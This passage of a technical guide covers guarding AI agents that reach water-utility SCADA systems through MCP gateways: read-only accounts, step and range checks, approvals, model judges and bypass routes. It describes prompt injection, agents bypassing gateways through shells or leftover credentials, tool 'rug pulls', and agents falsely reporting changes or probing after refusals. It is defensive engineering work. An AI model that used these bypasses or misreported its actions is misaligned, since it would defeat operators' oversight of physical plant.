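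Each tool is a script that a user writes, so its name may not match what it does. An engineer could write a tool called "read level" that also resets an alarm. Someone other than the author should read each script before adding the tool to the list.

In the setup guide, clients identify themselves with an API key, a fixed secret, instead of an OAuth token. The module implements the June 2025 revision of MCP, which already required OAuth clients to request each token for a named server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An API key by itself has no such restriction, and if several engineers share one, the SCADA server can't distinguish between them. A gateway in front of the module can accept a separate token from each engineer and hold the key without sharing it with them, but it has to support both the module's older revision of MCP and the current one.

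### AVEVA's gateways

In AVEVA's slides, Hawkes proposes a different layout, with one main agent and an MCP gateway in front of each product, including PI and several SCADA products. Separate gateways limit the damage if an intruder takes over one, since each needs credentials only for its own product. But they make permissions harder to keep consistent. If an analyst becomes an operator or leaves the company, administrators have to update every gateway, and any they miss will keep applying the old permissions. A shared login system with common groups would reduce that work.

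The drawing also includes a gateway for hypervisors (programs that run several virtual computers on one machine), routers and firewalls. Access to these needs stricter limits than access to any single pump, because an agent that can change a firewall rule could open a path to the PLCs that bypasses all the tool gateways. A plant should not give these tools to any agent that also has plant tools or that reads outside text.

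Another of Hawkes' slides lists "No Privileged Middleware" among AVEVA's design principles. This presumably means software between the user and the product should have no more rights than the user, which would rule out a shared account with full write rights. Afshari's slides show a single login across PI products that can connect to a company's own login system. If the PI MCP Server used that login, PI could apply each analyst's permissions, but the roadmap doesn't commit AVEVA to this. Hawkes' presentation includes a disclaimer that nothing in it promises a product or feature.

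### Why "read-only" has to hold below the tool

Several of these products are read-only by default only because their tool servers offer no tools that write. Using an account without write permission is a stronger protection, because it blocks writes whatever the tool server does.

The PI tool server offers eight read-only tools. It logs in with a PI user name and password that the engineer stores in the host's configuration file. If that account can change PI data, any other program that reads the file can connect to PI directly and change data too. The remedy is a read-only PI account limited to the points the agent needs. The suggested configuration also approves all eight tools in advance, so Claude never asks permission to use them. That is reasonable for a harmless query, but the engineer then doesn't notice when an injected instruction makes the agent collect a year of data.

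Ignition-mcp blocks writes until the user changes a setting. Under its setup instructions, though, the administrator gives its API key read and write access to the SCADA server from the start, so the protection is one line in a file on the user's computer. An agent that can edit files there might change that line, for instance while trying to fix an error.

The quick setup for ignition-mcp makes engineers more likely to leave write access on by mistake. Ignition's built-in interface doesn't provide live tag values or tag history, so ignition-mcp gets them through an additional component on the SCADA server. The quickest way to install this component is to turn on write access and ask the agent to do it. An engineer who only wants to read history may follow these steps and forget to turn write access off, a risk that manual installation avoids.

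When writes are enabled, each change also needs a "confirm" flag in the call. According to the documentation, the model sets this flag after the user approves the action. But a model that follows an injected instruction can set the flag without the user's approval. To prevent this, the approval has to reach the gateway from the user through a channel the model can't use.

The user can also restrict writing to certain tags, by exact name or by pattern. Without this optional restriction, the agent can write to every tag that the SCADA server lets the component change.

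Nodeblue's server has a single option that enables both tag writes and a tool that runs any script on the SCADA server. With that option on, a list of permitted tags in the gateway would offer little protection, because a script can write to a tag without naming it in any argument that the gateway checks. The gateway should therefore hide the script tool and refuse all calls to it. Nodeblue describes these writes as "unaudited" and recommends them only for test systems or for users who fully understand what the agent can touch. It also sells a larger product with audited and approved writes, so it has an interest in pointing out the free version's limits. Nodeblue's sample command logs in as "admin", and an engineer who copies it may give the agent an administrator's rights even if the agent only needs to read data.

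A tool server's own labels can't replace these limits. MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool, such as one saying the tool is read-only, but requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. Tools that accept database queries, such as one in ignition-mcp, need particular care because SQL can change or delete data as well as read it. A read-only database account guarantees that a query changes nothing, whereas a filter that searches queries for forbidden words may miss some.

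The SCADA server can also restrict access on the tag itself. If it makes the alarm limit read-only for all service accounts, neither a badly written script nor an administrator's mistake at the gateway can raise the limit. Engineers can still change it under their own accounts. Values that no agent should ever change are better protected on the tag, because the protection remains when the company replaces the gateway or adds another tool server.

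### A separate identity for the agent

CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in logs, which makes incidents easier to investigate. Suppose the SCADA server's log shows that an operator's account started Pump B at 03:10. If the agent shares that account, the log doesn't show whether the operator started the pump or the agent did so while the operator was reading a summary. An investigator would need to talk to the operator in the first case and search everything the agent had read in the second. If the agent instead uses the account of the program that copies the historian, the investigator may mistakenly look for a fault in that program.

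A separate identity also lets the company react faster, because it can suspend the agent without locking out the operator. When both use one account, this is impossible, and the set *A* in the intersection rule has no effect because the gateway can't distinguish the agent from its user and so can't apply stricter limits to it.

The log should therefore record the operator, the agent, the tool, the tag and the new value for each call. With ignition-mcp, these records end up in two logs. Configuration changes appear in Ignition's audit log under the name of the API key, which the instructions suggest calling "claude". Tag writes go through the additional component, which has its own log. An auditor who checked only the audit log could miss the pump start, and the key's name would identify the AI but not the person using it.

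The gateway also needs to recognise the agent by something other than the name the client gives itself. Registering the client with the company's login system helps, but MCP's guidance warns that an attacker's program on a user's computer can pose as a legitimate desktop application during login, and the user sees the legitimate name. A plant might accept this risk for read-only tools, but for "start pump" it would be safer to run the host on a company-managed server, with a secret that never reaches the operators' computers.

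## How a gateway checks a single call

A company may let an operator's agent change the target level at Station B, but that permission allows a dangerous target of 9 m as well as a sensible one of 7.5 m. The gateway therefore has to check the value in each call against the plant's current state.

### The sequence of checks

Once the permission rules have let a call through, a gateway could check it like this:

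```
for each call that would write to a tag:
  form       fields complete, value a number, unit correct?   if not, refuse
  tag        tag listed in the asset register?                if not, refuse
  range      lowest <= new value <= highest?                  if not, refuse
  step       |new value - current value| <= largest step?     if not, refuse
  wait       time since last change >= shortest wait?         if not, refuse
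  state      readings fresh, plant ready for this change?     if not, refuse
  approval   reviewer approves this exact call in time?       if not, refuse
             then repeat range, step, wait and state
  execute    write the new value
  read-back  does the controller hold the new value?          if not, alert operator
  log        record the call, each check and the result
every refusal also goes into the log
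```

The automatic checks come before the approval so that people review only the calls that pass. Joo and Kim used a similar sequence on their air-handling plant, with extra limits on the total change per hour and per run but no approval step. Their safety layer passed 36 of the agents' 61 commands, so a reviewer placed after it would have had 25 fewer to judge.

Each step depends on knowledge that somebody has to keep up to date. A plausible division of the work is:

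| Step | What the gateway needs to know | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fields, types and units of each tool | Developer of the tool server |
| Tag | Which address belongs to which equipment | Control engineers |
| Range, step, wait | Safe limits, and how fast the process responds | Process engineers |
| State | Which other readings matter, and how old they may be | Process engineers and operators |
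| Approval | Who may approve what, and who is on duty | Shift supervisor |
| Execute | The tool server and credential to use | Gateway administrator |
| Read-back | Where the new value appears, and after how long | Control engineers |
| Log | What to record and how long to keep it | Security team |

The gateway can't check a tag by name alone because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the same pump command can be a named symbol on one PLC and a numbered register on another. If a tool accepts both, a rule about "Station B pump command" won't catch a write to the register number. The asset register has to list every address of each piece of equipment, and the gateway should refuse any address that isn't listed. If an engineer renumbers the registers during a PLC upgrade and forgets to update the asset register, the gateway may apply a tank's limits to a pump.

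The gateway has to read the current target from the SCADA server for the step check, because the agent's figure may be old or invented. If an operator has lowered the target to 6.5 m by hand and the agent still assumes 7 m, its request for 7.5 m is a step of 1 m, not 0.5 m. The wait should also count changes by anyone, so that an agent doesn't reverse what an operator did five minutes earlier. Joo and Kim's layer checks for recent changes by a person, but their 14 runs didn't test this because no person wrote to the plant during them.

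The state check needs readings from outside the station. If the agent raises Station B's target, the PLC may start Pump B to fill the tank, even though the call only changes the target. Because the two pumps share a main, the gateway should refuse to raise the target while Pump A is running. It also needs a maximum age for Pump A's status, such as two minutes if the SCADA server polls every 60 seconds. If the link to Station A is down, the status is unknown and the gateway should refuse the call.

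After waiting for at least one new poll, the gateway can read the value back to check whether the PLC has overwritten what the agent wrote. If the connection fails during a write, the gateway can't tell whether the write went through, so it should read the target before retrying. If the first write did go through, repeating "set the target to 7.5 m" would change nothing, but repeating "raise the target by 0.5 m" would take it from 7.5 m to 8 m.

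Some of Joo and Kim's agents reported changes they had never made, so Joo and Kim recommend treating the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, as the record of what happened. The host could show the user the agent's answer alongside the value that the gateway read back.

### Two requests for a higher tank level

Suppose the company now lets the operator's agent change target levels, which it previously allowed only from the SCADA screen. The target at Station B is 7 m. Process engineers allow targets from 5 to 8 m, steps of at most 0.5 m, and one change every 30 minutes. Pump A is off.

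An operator first asks for 9 m. The call has a valid form and names a known tag, but 9 m is above the allowed range, so the gateway rejects it without human review. The upper limit is 8 m, half a metre below the tank's high-level alarm. With a target of 9 m, the PLC would hold the level above the alarm point, and operators might get used to ignoring the alarm.

The gateway could replace 9 m with 8 m, but the agent might then tell the operator that the target is 9 m. Rejecting the call and giving the reason is better.

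The operator then asks for 8 m. This is within the range, but it would be a step of 1 m:

| Time | Requested target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 9 m | Refused: above 8 m |
| 10:01 | 8 m | Refused: step of 1 m |
| 10:02 | 7.5 m | Supervisor approves; target changes at 10:05 |
| 10:06 | 8 m | Refused: only 1 minute since the last change |
| 10:35 | 8 m | Supervisor approves; target changes at 10:37 |

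The wait gives people time to see the effect of the first change. The tank gains half a metre in about 8 minutes if no water leaves it, or about 19 minutes if customers draw 100 m³/h. In either case, the level should be steady at 7.5 m by 10:35, and if it is still rising, something is wrong. At a demand of 140 m³/h, however, the same rise takes almost 38 minutes. The state check can cover this case by requiring the level to be close to the current target before another increase.

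These limits still let an agent move the target from 5 m to 8 m in six steps over two and a half hours. It could also move the target up and down all day, which would wear out the pump. A limit on the total change prevents both. If the gateway adds up all changes regardless of direction and allows 1 m a day, the operator's request for 8 m uses the whole allowance.

Agents often react to a refusal by trying something else. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for alternative paths by design, which users can experience as overreach. Requesting 7.5 m after being refused 8 m is reasonable, but repeated attempts may mean that the agent is stuck or following an injected instruction. Joo and Kim stopped a run after five refusals in a row. This happened once, when an agent kept requesting changes after using up its total allowance. A gateway can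 likewise suspend an agent's write access after repeated refusals and notify the operator.

### The Device Context Protocol

Engineers usually write such checks separately for each plant. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes building some of them into the protocol between agents and small devices. Each device has a manifest, a file that lists its commands and the permission each one requires. For every parameter, the manifest gives the type, the unit and, where needed, the permitted range. A program called the Bridge compares each call with the manifest before sending anything to the device.

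Declaring the unit addresses a common mistake. A model asked to raise the temperature to 72 may send a Fahrenheit value to a device that expects Celsius. The protocol also supports dry runs, in which the device returns the predicted result of a command without carrying it out. At Station B, this could be how long the pump would have to run to reach the new target.

Yang tested the idea on a smart lamp with three commands: set the brightness, set a text label and restart. Five models from four Chinese companies received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 usable calls. Yang then checked all the calls against four protocols.

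The Bridge rejected all 138 calls that tried to restart the lamp without permission. It also rejected 125 of 160 calls (78%) that followed prompt injections. Plain MCP and an earlier adaptation of MCP for small devices rejected at most 1% of calls in these two categories. A carefully written description in OpenAPI, a common format for web services, did as well as the new protocol.

In 153 of the 160 calls, the model had copied the injected text into the lamp's label, and limits on the label's length and characters blocked 118 of these. The other seven calls tried to restart the lamp, and the permission check blocked them all. Together, these 125 blocked calls make up the 78%. The 35 calls that got through could change only the label. That is harmless on a lamp, but if an agent in a plant could write alarm comments, the same text might later mislead another agent that reads them.

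The protocol originally had no limits on text, and in a first test it rejected 30% of the injection calls, compared with about 50% for OpenAPI. Yang added the limits after seeing this result, so the test influenced the design it was meant to evaluate. When Yang ran the same 295 calls again, the protocol matched OpenAPI at 50%. One caption in the paper still gives that figure.

Range checks rejected only 11% of the calls in their category, and unit checks only 6%, mostly because the models had already corrected the value. For example, models told to set the brightness to 200 usually sent 100. The comparison with plain MCP is also less impressive than it looks, because MCP tools can declare ranges and a login can carry scopes. A tool gateway that uses both could probably reject most of the same calls.

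The protocol covers only the early checks. Its permissions don't limit how often an agent may use a command or with which values. With a range of 5 to 8 m in the manifest, the Bridge would let the target jump from 7 m to 8 m in one step, whether or not Pump A was running. Yang didn't test industrial equipment or the leading closed models. The checks added almost no delay. On the same hardware, a call took 15.60 milliseconds with them and 15.59 milliseconds with a simpler protocol that had none.

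### Checks on reads

A read can't move water, but it can overload the historian, as the 200-boiler query would have, and it can bring hostile text to the model. The number of values that a query returns is roughly

*values* = *tags* × *time span* ÷ *interval* × *figures per interval*

Suppose the gateway allows 10 tags, 31 days and 5,000 values per query. An agent requests 30 days of both tank levels at one value a second, or about 5.2 million values. The gateway can instead return the hourly average, minimum and maximum for each tank level, a total of 4,320 values (2 tags × 720 hours × 3 figures).

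A limit on the number of values returned would not stop every harmful query, so the gateway also limits tags and time span. Without the tag limit, an agent could request the latest reading of 1,000 tags, a small query that reveals much of the plant's inventory. Without the time limit, it could request monthly averages of one tag over ten years. The answer would contain only 120 figures, but a historian that calculates averages on request might have to read 315 million stored values to produce them.

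An agent can get around per-query limits by splitting a large query into smaller ones. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists oversized requests and "tool-call storms" among the threats that companies should monitor. A gateway can prevent both by capping the number of values each agent can retrieve per hour and running each agent's queries one at a time.

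Forced averaging fits the advice of CISA and its partners to send summaries out of the plant where possible. But averages hide short events. If both pumps run together for 3 minutes and the pressure in the main drops from 4 bar to 1 bar, the hourly average is still 3.85 bar, and an engineer would probably not notice the drop. The gateway should therefore also return the minimum, which in this case is 1 bar. Its response must also indicate that the gateway changed the interval, or the agent may present an hourly average as a reading.

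The gateway needs to handle text in the results separately. A history query should return only numbers, times, units and quality codes, so the gateway can drop everything else. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and overlong text, and treating an instruction where data belongs as a strong warning sign. Their position paper includes no tests, but the checks are simple. For example, if a field that should contain "on" or "off" contains a sentence, the gateway can reject the whole result.

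Alarm comments are harder to check, because the agent needs their text. The gateway can label a comment as untrusted, or remove it and give the engineer a link to the original. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic's coding agent uses labels. A program scans the results of tool calls and adds a warning to suspicious text before the agent receives it. Removal is more reliable, because a model can ignore a label and follow instructions in the comment. However, removal also hides useful comments from the agent, such as "level sensor drifting". Labels are reasonable for an agent that can only read, but removal is better for one that can also write.

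### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval is useful only if the reviewer can tell a good call from a bad one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The call that sets Station B's target to 7.5 m contains nothing about Pump A or the time since the last change. For that call, the supervisor's screen could show:

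| Item | What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Station B, target level of the tank | Asset register |
| Current value | 7.0 m, read 20 seconds ago | SCADA server |
| New value | 7.5 m | The call that the gateway will send |
| Reason | The operator's request, word for word | Host |
| Consequence | Pump B runs for at least 8 minutes; Pump A is off and has to stay off | Gateway's calculation |

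The reason should quote the operator's own words, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction can invent a convincing explanation. If the operator asked only for a summary of the work orders, the supervisor can see that the change doesn't fit the request. This check relies on the host to pass the words on faithfully, so an intruder using other software could still forge them.

Many existing screens show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. Because these are all reports of damage, they don't show how often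 uninformative prompts lead to damage.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the screen also show whether an action is reversible and offer a way to modify it. A modified value has to go through all the checks again. The guide recommends that the agent pause if nobody answers. At the pumping stations, a request could expire after ten minutes, so that a supervisor returning from a break doesn't approve a change based on old readings.

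The gateway must also send exactly the call the supervisor approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", which shows that the approved action can differ from the one the system carries out. To prevent this, the gateway can store the approved call and send that copy, instead of having the agent resubmit it. It also has to repeat the checks that depend on the plant's current state, because Pump A may have started while the supervisor was reviewing the call.

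### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises earlier research which found that few users paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts from agents and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

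Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

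Anthropic published the result to promote an automated alternative, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A supervisor responsible for a real tank may be far more careful. The decline over the session is more relevant to a plant because it suggests that every unnecessary request makes the next review less reliable.

People may not answer approval requests carefully even when there are only a few. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They approved an unrequested phone call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. People apparently distinguish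 between consequences when a prompt describes them in plain language, which supports showing the consequences on the supervisor's screen.

The wait between changes also limits the number of approvals. At one change per 30 minutes, each station can produce about 16 approvals in an eight-hour shift. A denied request doesn't start a new wait, so an agent could ask again immediately. The gateway therefore has to limit requests as well as changes.

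### Standing approvals and bounded plans

Products often reduce the number of prompts by offering an "always allow" button, which was how the write in the WinCC demonstration went through without a confirmation. Clicking it also approves later calls that the user has not seen. If an operator clicks "always allow" when approving a change in the target from 7.0 to 7.2 m, the agent could later set it to 5 m without asking.

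Standing approvals are common in software development. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The gateway should therefore handle its own approvals for a plant and offer no "always" option, whatever the user has chosen in the host.

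Rules written in advance are more precise, but users may not write useful ones. In Yan's study, another 35 participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who decided on every action. Most of the unwanted actions went through because participants approved them when asked. Yan assigned some of this group separately to increase its size, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

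At a plant, engineers rather than users can write the rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order: block what is never acceptable, then allow what is low-risk, then send the rest to a person, with actions sorted by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The gateway for the pumping stations might always refuse changes to alarm limits, allow target levels between 6.8 and 7.2 m without approval, and require approval for anything else.

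A company can also let people approve a whole plan. The plan for the operator's request might be:

- Raise Station B's target from 7 m to 7.5 m at 22:00, and to 8 m no earlier than 22:30.
- Stop if Pump A starts, or if the level passes 8.2 m.
- Expire at 23:30.

The supervisor makes one decision instead of two, and the reduction would be much larger for a job with twenty steps. The supervisor also sees the final target of 8 m from the start, whereas two separate requests for half a metre each might look harmless.

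There is some evidence that people read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests. These rates may exaggerate the difference in care, because rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, and most individual commands are harmless.

A plan is safe only if the gateway can enforce its limits, so it must specify tags, values, times and stop conditions. The gateway can't enforce "Keep the tanks at a good level overnight", so approving it would amount to a standing approval. The gateway must also repeat the automatic checks before every step, because the plant may have changed since the supervisor approved the plan. Plans suit routine jobs with predictable steps. If something unexpected happens during the job, the agent should stop and ask for a new approval.

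### Fixed rules and model judges

All the automatic checks so far are fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same inputs. A rule that limits the target to 8 m still rejects 9 m even if a work order claims that the supervisor approved it. But fixed rules can't determine whether the operator wanted the change. If an operator asks for a summary and an injected instruction makes the agent set the target to 7.5 m, the call passes every check from form to state.

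A second model can act as a judge, comparing the call with the user's request. Anthropic's judge for its coding agent flags doubtful calls in a quick pass, then reasons about them in a slower one. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge, and removes the tool results because they might contain injected text.

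Under this design, a judge at the pumping stations would not see the tank level or the status of Pump A. The models in the test by Taukoor and colleagues also lacked such readings. The gateway could give the judge these readings, but the fixed state check uses them more reliably. A judge is more useful for deciding whether the user asked for the change.

Published error rates for judges vary widely. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of AmPermBench, a test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich that used deliberately vague requests, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job. In the table, a miss is a dangerous call that the judge allows, and a false alarm is a harmless call that it blocks.

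| Test of Anthropic's judge | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, vague requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The choice of test cases probably explains much of the difference. A judge can easily recognise a command that would delete a database, but "cancel my job" doesn't specify which job, so the judge has less to compare the call with. AmPermBench also measured the whole system, in which some file edits never reach the judge. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said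 as consent.

CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with the number of real problems. If an agent makes 10,000 calls a year and 10 are dangerous, the judge stops about 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones at a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At the AmPermBench rates, it stops 2 dangerous calls and almost 2,000 harmless ones, so operators would soon ignore it or switch it off.

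Fixed rules cause false alarms too, though for different reasons. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a rule-based system raised false alarms in 22 runs, including 15 in which the user had given permission only in free text, which the list of permitted recipients didn't reflect. In *Parallax* (2026), a test of a layered checking system, the fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but the system blocked 18 when the researchers applied a trained classifier to every kind of action. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because its makers had trained it on injected text rather than agents' actions.

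That kind of false alarm can be acceptable at a plant because the same check stops anyone from raising the limit just by typing a sentence. If an operator tells the agent that 8.2 m is fine tonight, the gateway still refuses until a process engineer changes the limit, which causes an inconvenient delay.

The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with fixed rules first and a judge between the state check and the human approval. The judge should be able to refuse a call or add a warning to the supervisor's screen, but not overrule a fixed limit or replace the supervisor. A warning may not stop a person from approving a bad call. In a third group in Yan's study, a model sent all seven unwanted actions to the participants for a decision, and they still approved 46% of them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

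## How a gateway can fail or be bypassed

A gateway checks only the calls that reach it, so an agent that has another way to reach the equipment can bypass it. The checks also depend on the gateway's data about the plant, which may include a wrong label or an outdated limit. The gateway can also break down, or an intruder can take it over.

### Other routes to the equipment

An agent may be able to bypass the gateway if the engineer's host application also gives it a shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer. If the gateway refuses a call to start Pump B, for example, the agent might find the SCADA tool server's address in a configuration file and call the server directly, or use a database password that someone left in a script. The gateway's log would show only the refused call.

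*Governed MCP* (2026) points out that an agent that controls the host can skip safety checks running inside it. The paper proposes moving the gateway into the kernel, the core of the operating system. It argues that one gateway can cover every kind of agent because all MCP tool calls use the same message format. But commands that an agent runs in a shell don't have to use MCP.

A network checkpoint also controls only the traffic that passes through it. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) describes a proxy on a supplier's connection to an older PLC. The proxy restricts which functions the supplier may use, but sessions started from an engineering workstation inside the control network bypass it. The paper therefore rates its requirement to authenticate every source of commands as only partly met.

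Each route needs its own remedy:

| Route past the gateway | Remedy | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call to a tool server | The tool server accepts only the gateway's credential | An intruder who steals that credential |
| Shell on the agent's host | Remove it, or move it to a machine with no path to the plant | Programs that the agent writes and a person runs in the plant |
| Database login on the host | Delete it, or limit the account to reading | Disclosure and overload |
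| Second tool server | Only administrators may add servers to the host | Computers that the company doesn't manage |
| Direct message to an older PLC | Firewall between the agent's zone and the PLC's | Anyone with a foothold in the PLC's zone |

The plant can also look for bypasses by checking that every write the SCADA server records under the tool server's account matches an entry in the gateway's log. If a pump starts and neither log has a command for it, the PLC may have started it automatically, or someone may have sent the PLC a message directly. This check can reveal a bypass only after the pump has started, but it can help the plant prevent another.

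An ordinary program should do this comparison. Joo and Kim made a diagnosis task from a real incident at their air-handling plant, in which a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server. Agents earned between 40% and 55% of the available points on average, depending on how they were given the lesson that the operators had drawn from the incident.

Zhang and colleagues recommend logging at every stage, from the user's request to the final answer. If the host also keeps a log, an investigator could find the shell command that the agent ran after the gateway refused its call.

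### Calls that are safe only one at a time

Starting either Pump A or Pump B is harmless when both are off, but running both draws 360 m³/h from a main that can deliver only 250 m³/h, so the pressure falls. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this general problem as "tool chaining abuse", in which several low-risk tools combine to cause serious harm without breaking any single rule.

A rule that checks the other pump's status catches the second start only if the status is current. The SCADA server polls each PLC every 60 seconds, so Pump A may run for almost a minute while its status still reads "off". The gateway therefore has to count the flow of pumps it has just allowed to start, as well as those it can confirm are running:

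*running* + *reserved* + *new* ≤ 250 m³/h

If the SCADA server polls on the minute, two calls in quick succession would go like this:

| Time | Event | Running + reserved + new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:10 | Agent asks to start Pump A | 0 + 0 + 180 = 180 | Allowed; gateway reserves 180 |
| 10:00:30 | Agent asks to start Pump B | 0 + 180 + 180 = 360 | Refused |
| 10:01:00 | Poll shows Pump A running | 180 + 0 + 0 = 180 | Reservation becomes running flow |

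Without the reservation, the second request would add up to only 180 m³/h and pass. To apply the rule, the gateway needs:

- The layout: which pumps share a main, how much it can deliver and how much each pump draws.
- A recent status for both pumps, whoever started them.
- Every start that it has allowed but not yet confirmed, including starts by other agents. It has to check and reserve in one step, or two calls could both pass before either reservation exists.
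- The command that the PLC still holds. If the hard-wired switch has blocked Pump A, the pump may start later, so the gateway should keep the reservation until the command itself reads "off".

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a general version of such a check, in which a monitor keeps a record of the current state, updates it with each call, and uses it to decide whether to allow, block or modify the next one. At the pumping stations, the monitor would block a call to start Pump B when its record shows Pump A running. But if it updated the record only from agents' calls, it would miss a pump that an operator started from the SCADA screen, so it also needs readings from the plant.

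A gateway with all this information still can't block a pump start that isn't requested through it. For example, if Station B's level drops while Pump A is running, the PLC may start Pump B automatically. If each product had its own gateway, as in AVEVA's proposal, the gateways would also have to share their reservations. The hard-wired low-pressure switches suggested earlier protect the main in all these cases, and the gateway's rule reduces how often they have to act.

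A sequence of calls can also go wrong slowly. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture. Before each change, a gate copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and compared the result with nine limits.

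Without the gate, the model stopped aiming for the specified purity in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point and adopted the column's drifting values as its new targets. The gate allowed the early steps of this drift because each was safe for the next 30 minutes, and it intervened only when a forecast crossed a limit. It still reduced the accumulated deviation in the worst runs from 11.46 to 0.77.

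However, the gate could not bring the column back to specification. When it blocked a proposal, it restored the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. In one case it also rejected the model's attempt to return to the specification, because the forecast showed an impossible flow. A one-line change to the prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs of a follow-up test. A limit on total change, like the daily allowance suggested earlier, could also stop slow drift early.

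### Rules that protect the wrong thing

Suppose a technician replaces the communication equipment at both stations and accidentally swaps the tags for the two pumps' status. Pump A is running, but the tag named "Pump A status" now shows Pump B's status, which is "off". An agent asks to start Pump B. The gateway's rule requires Pump A to be off, so it reads the "Pump A status" tag, finds "off", and starts the second pump. It logs a valid call that passed every check.

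Misleading labels occur in real plants. Joo and Kim's plant had a humidity reading whose label suggested the wrong location, and a dew-point sensor that read too high and was not used for judgments. Agents that interpreted the plant's records with only tag names, units and quality marks avoided the most tempting mistake in 60.5% of trials. This rose to 80.2% when they had a written description of the sensors, their known faults and how the equipment was connected. Such a description would not help a fixed rule in the gateway, which uses whichever tag the asset register names, even if its value is implausible.

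The best time to find a swapped tag is before the gateway goes into use. An operator starts each pump in turn while a colleague at the station confirms which pump runs and which tag changes. Afterwards, the gateway can compare related readings. If "Pump A status" reads "off" while Station A's flow meter shows 180 m³/h, the gateway should refuse all pump starts. If the technician had swapped every tag of the two stations, the status and flow would still agree, so somebody would have to go to the pump again to find the error.

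Limits can also become outdated. During a repair, the main might deliver only 150 m³/h, but a gateway that still uses a limit of 250 m³/h would let a single pump draw 180 m³/h. Each limit should have an owner and an expiry date, after which the gateway refuses calls that depend on it. Joo and Kim keep assumptions as separate entries, each with a status and links to every calculation that uses it. If the gateway did the same, an engineer could mark the main's capacity as unconfirmed and block all the rules that rely on it, but only if the engineer heard about the repair.

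A gate can also block too much if a limit leaves no margin. In Rosenthal's main set of 250 runs, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions happened because the specified purity was exactly on a safety limit. Normal control overshot the specification slightly, and the gate treated this as a violation. In 221 interventions, it blocked the specification and replaced it with an identical one. At one operating point, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and the runs ended because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

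If the gateway at the pumping stations refused calls whenever the tank was above 8 m, and an operator set the target to exactly 8 m, a slight overshoot would block every further call. Operators who met these refusals every day might ask for the check to be switched off, so the limit needs to be far enough above the highest normal level to allow for overshoot.

### Tools that change after approval

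An administrator may approve a tool after reading its description and script, but Song and colleagues note that MCP doesn't stop the server from changing the description later. In the attack they call a "rug pull", a server works normally until people trust it, then adds malicious instructions. Some common launch commands make this easier because they download the server again every time it starts, so a restart can install a version nobody has reviewed. The team didn't test this attack separately, since a changed tool would work much like one that was malicious from the start.

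Well-meant changes can be dangerous too. Suppose an engineer edits the "start pump" script in Inductive Automation's module for Ignition to switch the pump to manual and try again if it doesn't start. The tool keeps the same name, description and arguments, but one approved call can now take the pump out of automatic control.

Pinning is the usual remedy for tools that change after approval. When the administrator approves a tool, the gateway calculates a hash of its name, description and argument definitions. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The gateway recalculates it whenever the server sends its tool list. If the result differs, the gateway hides the tool and blocks calls to it until somebody approves the new version.

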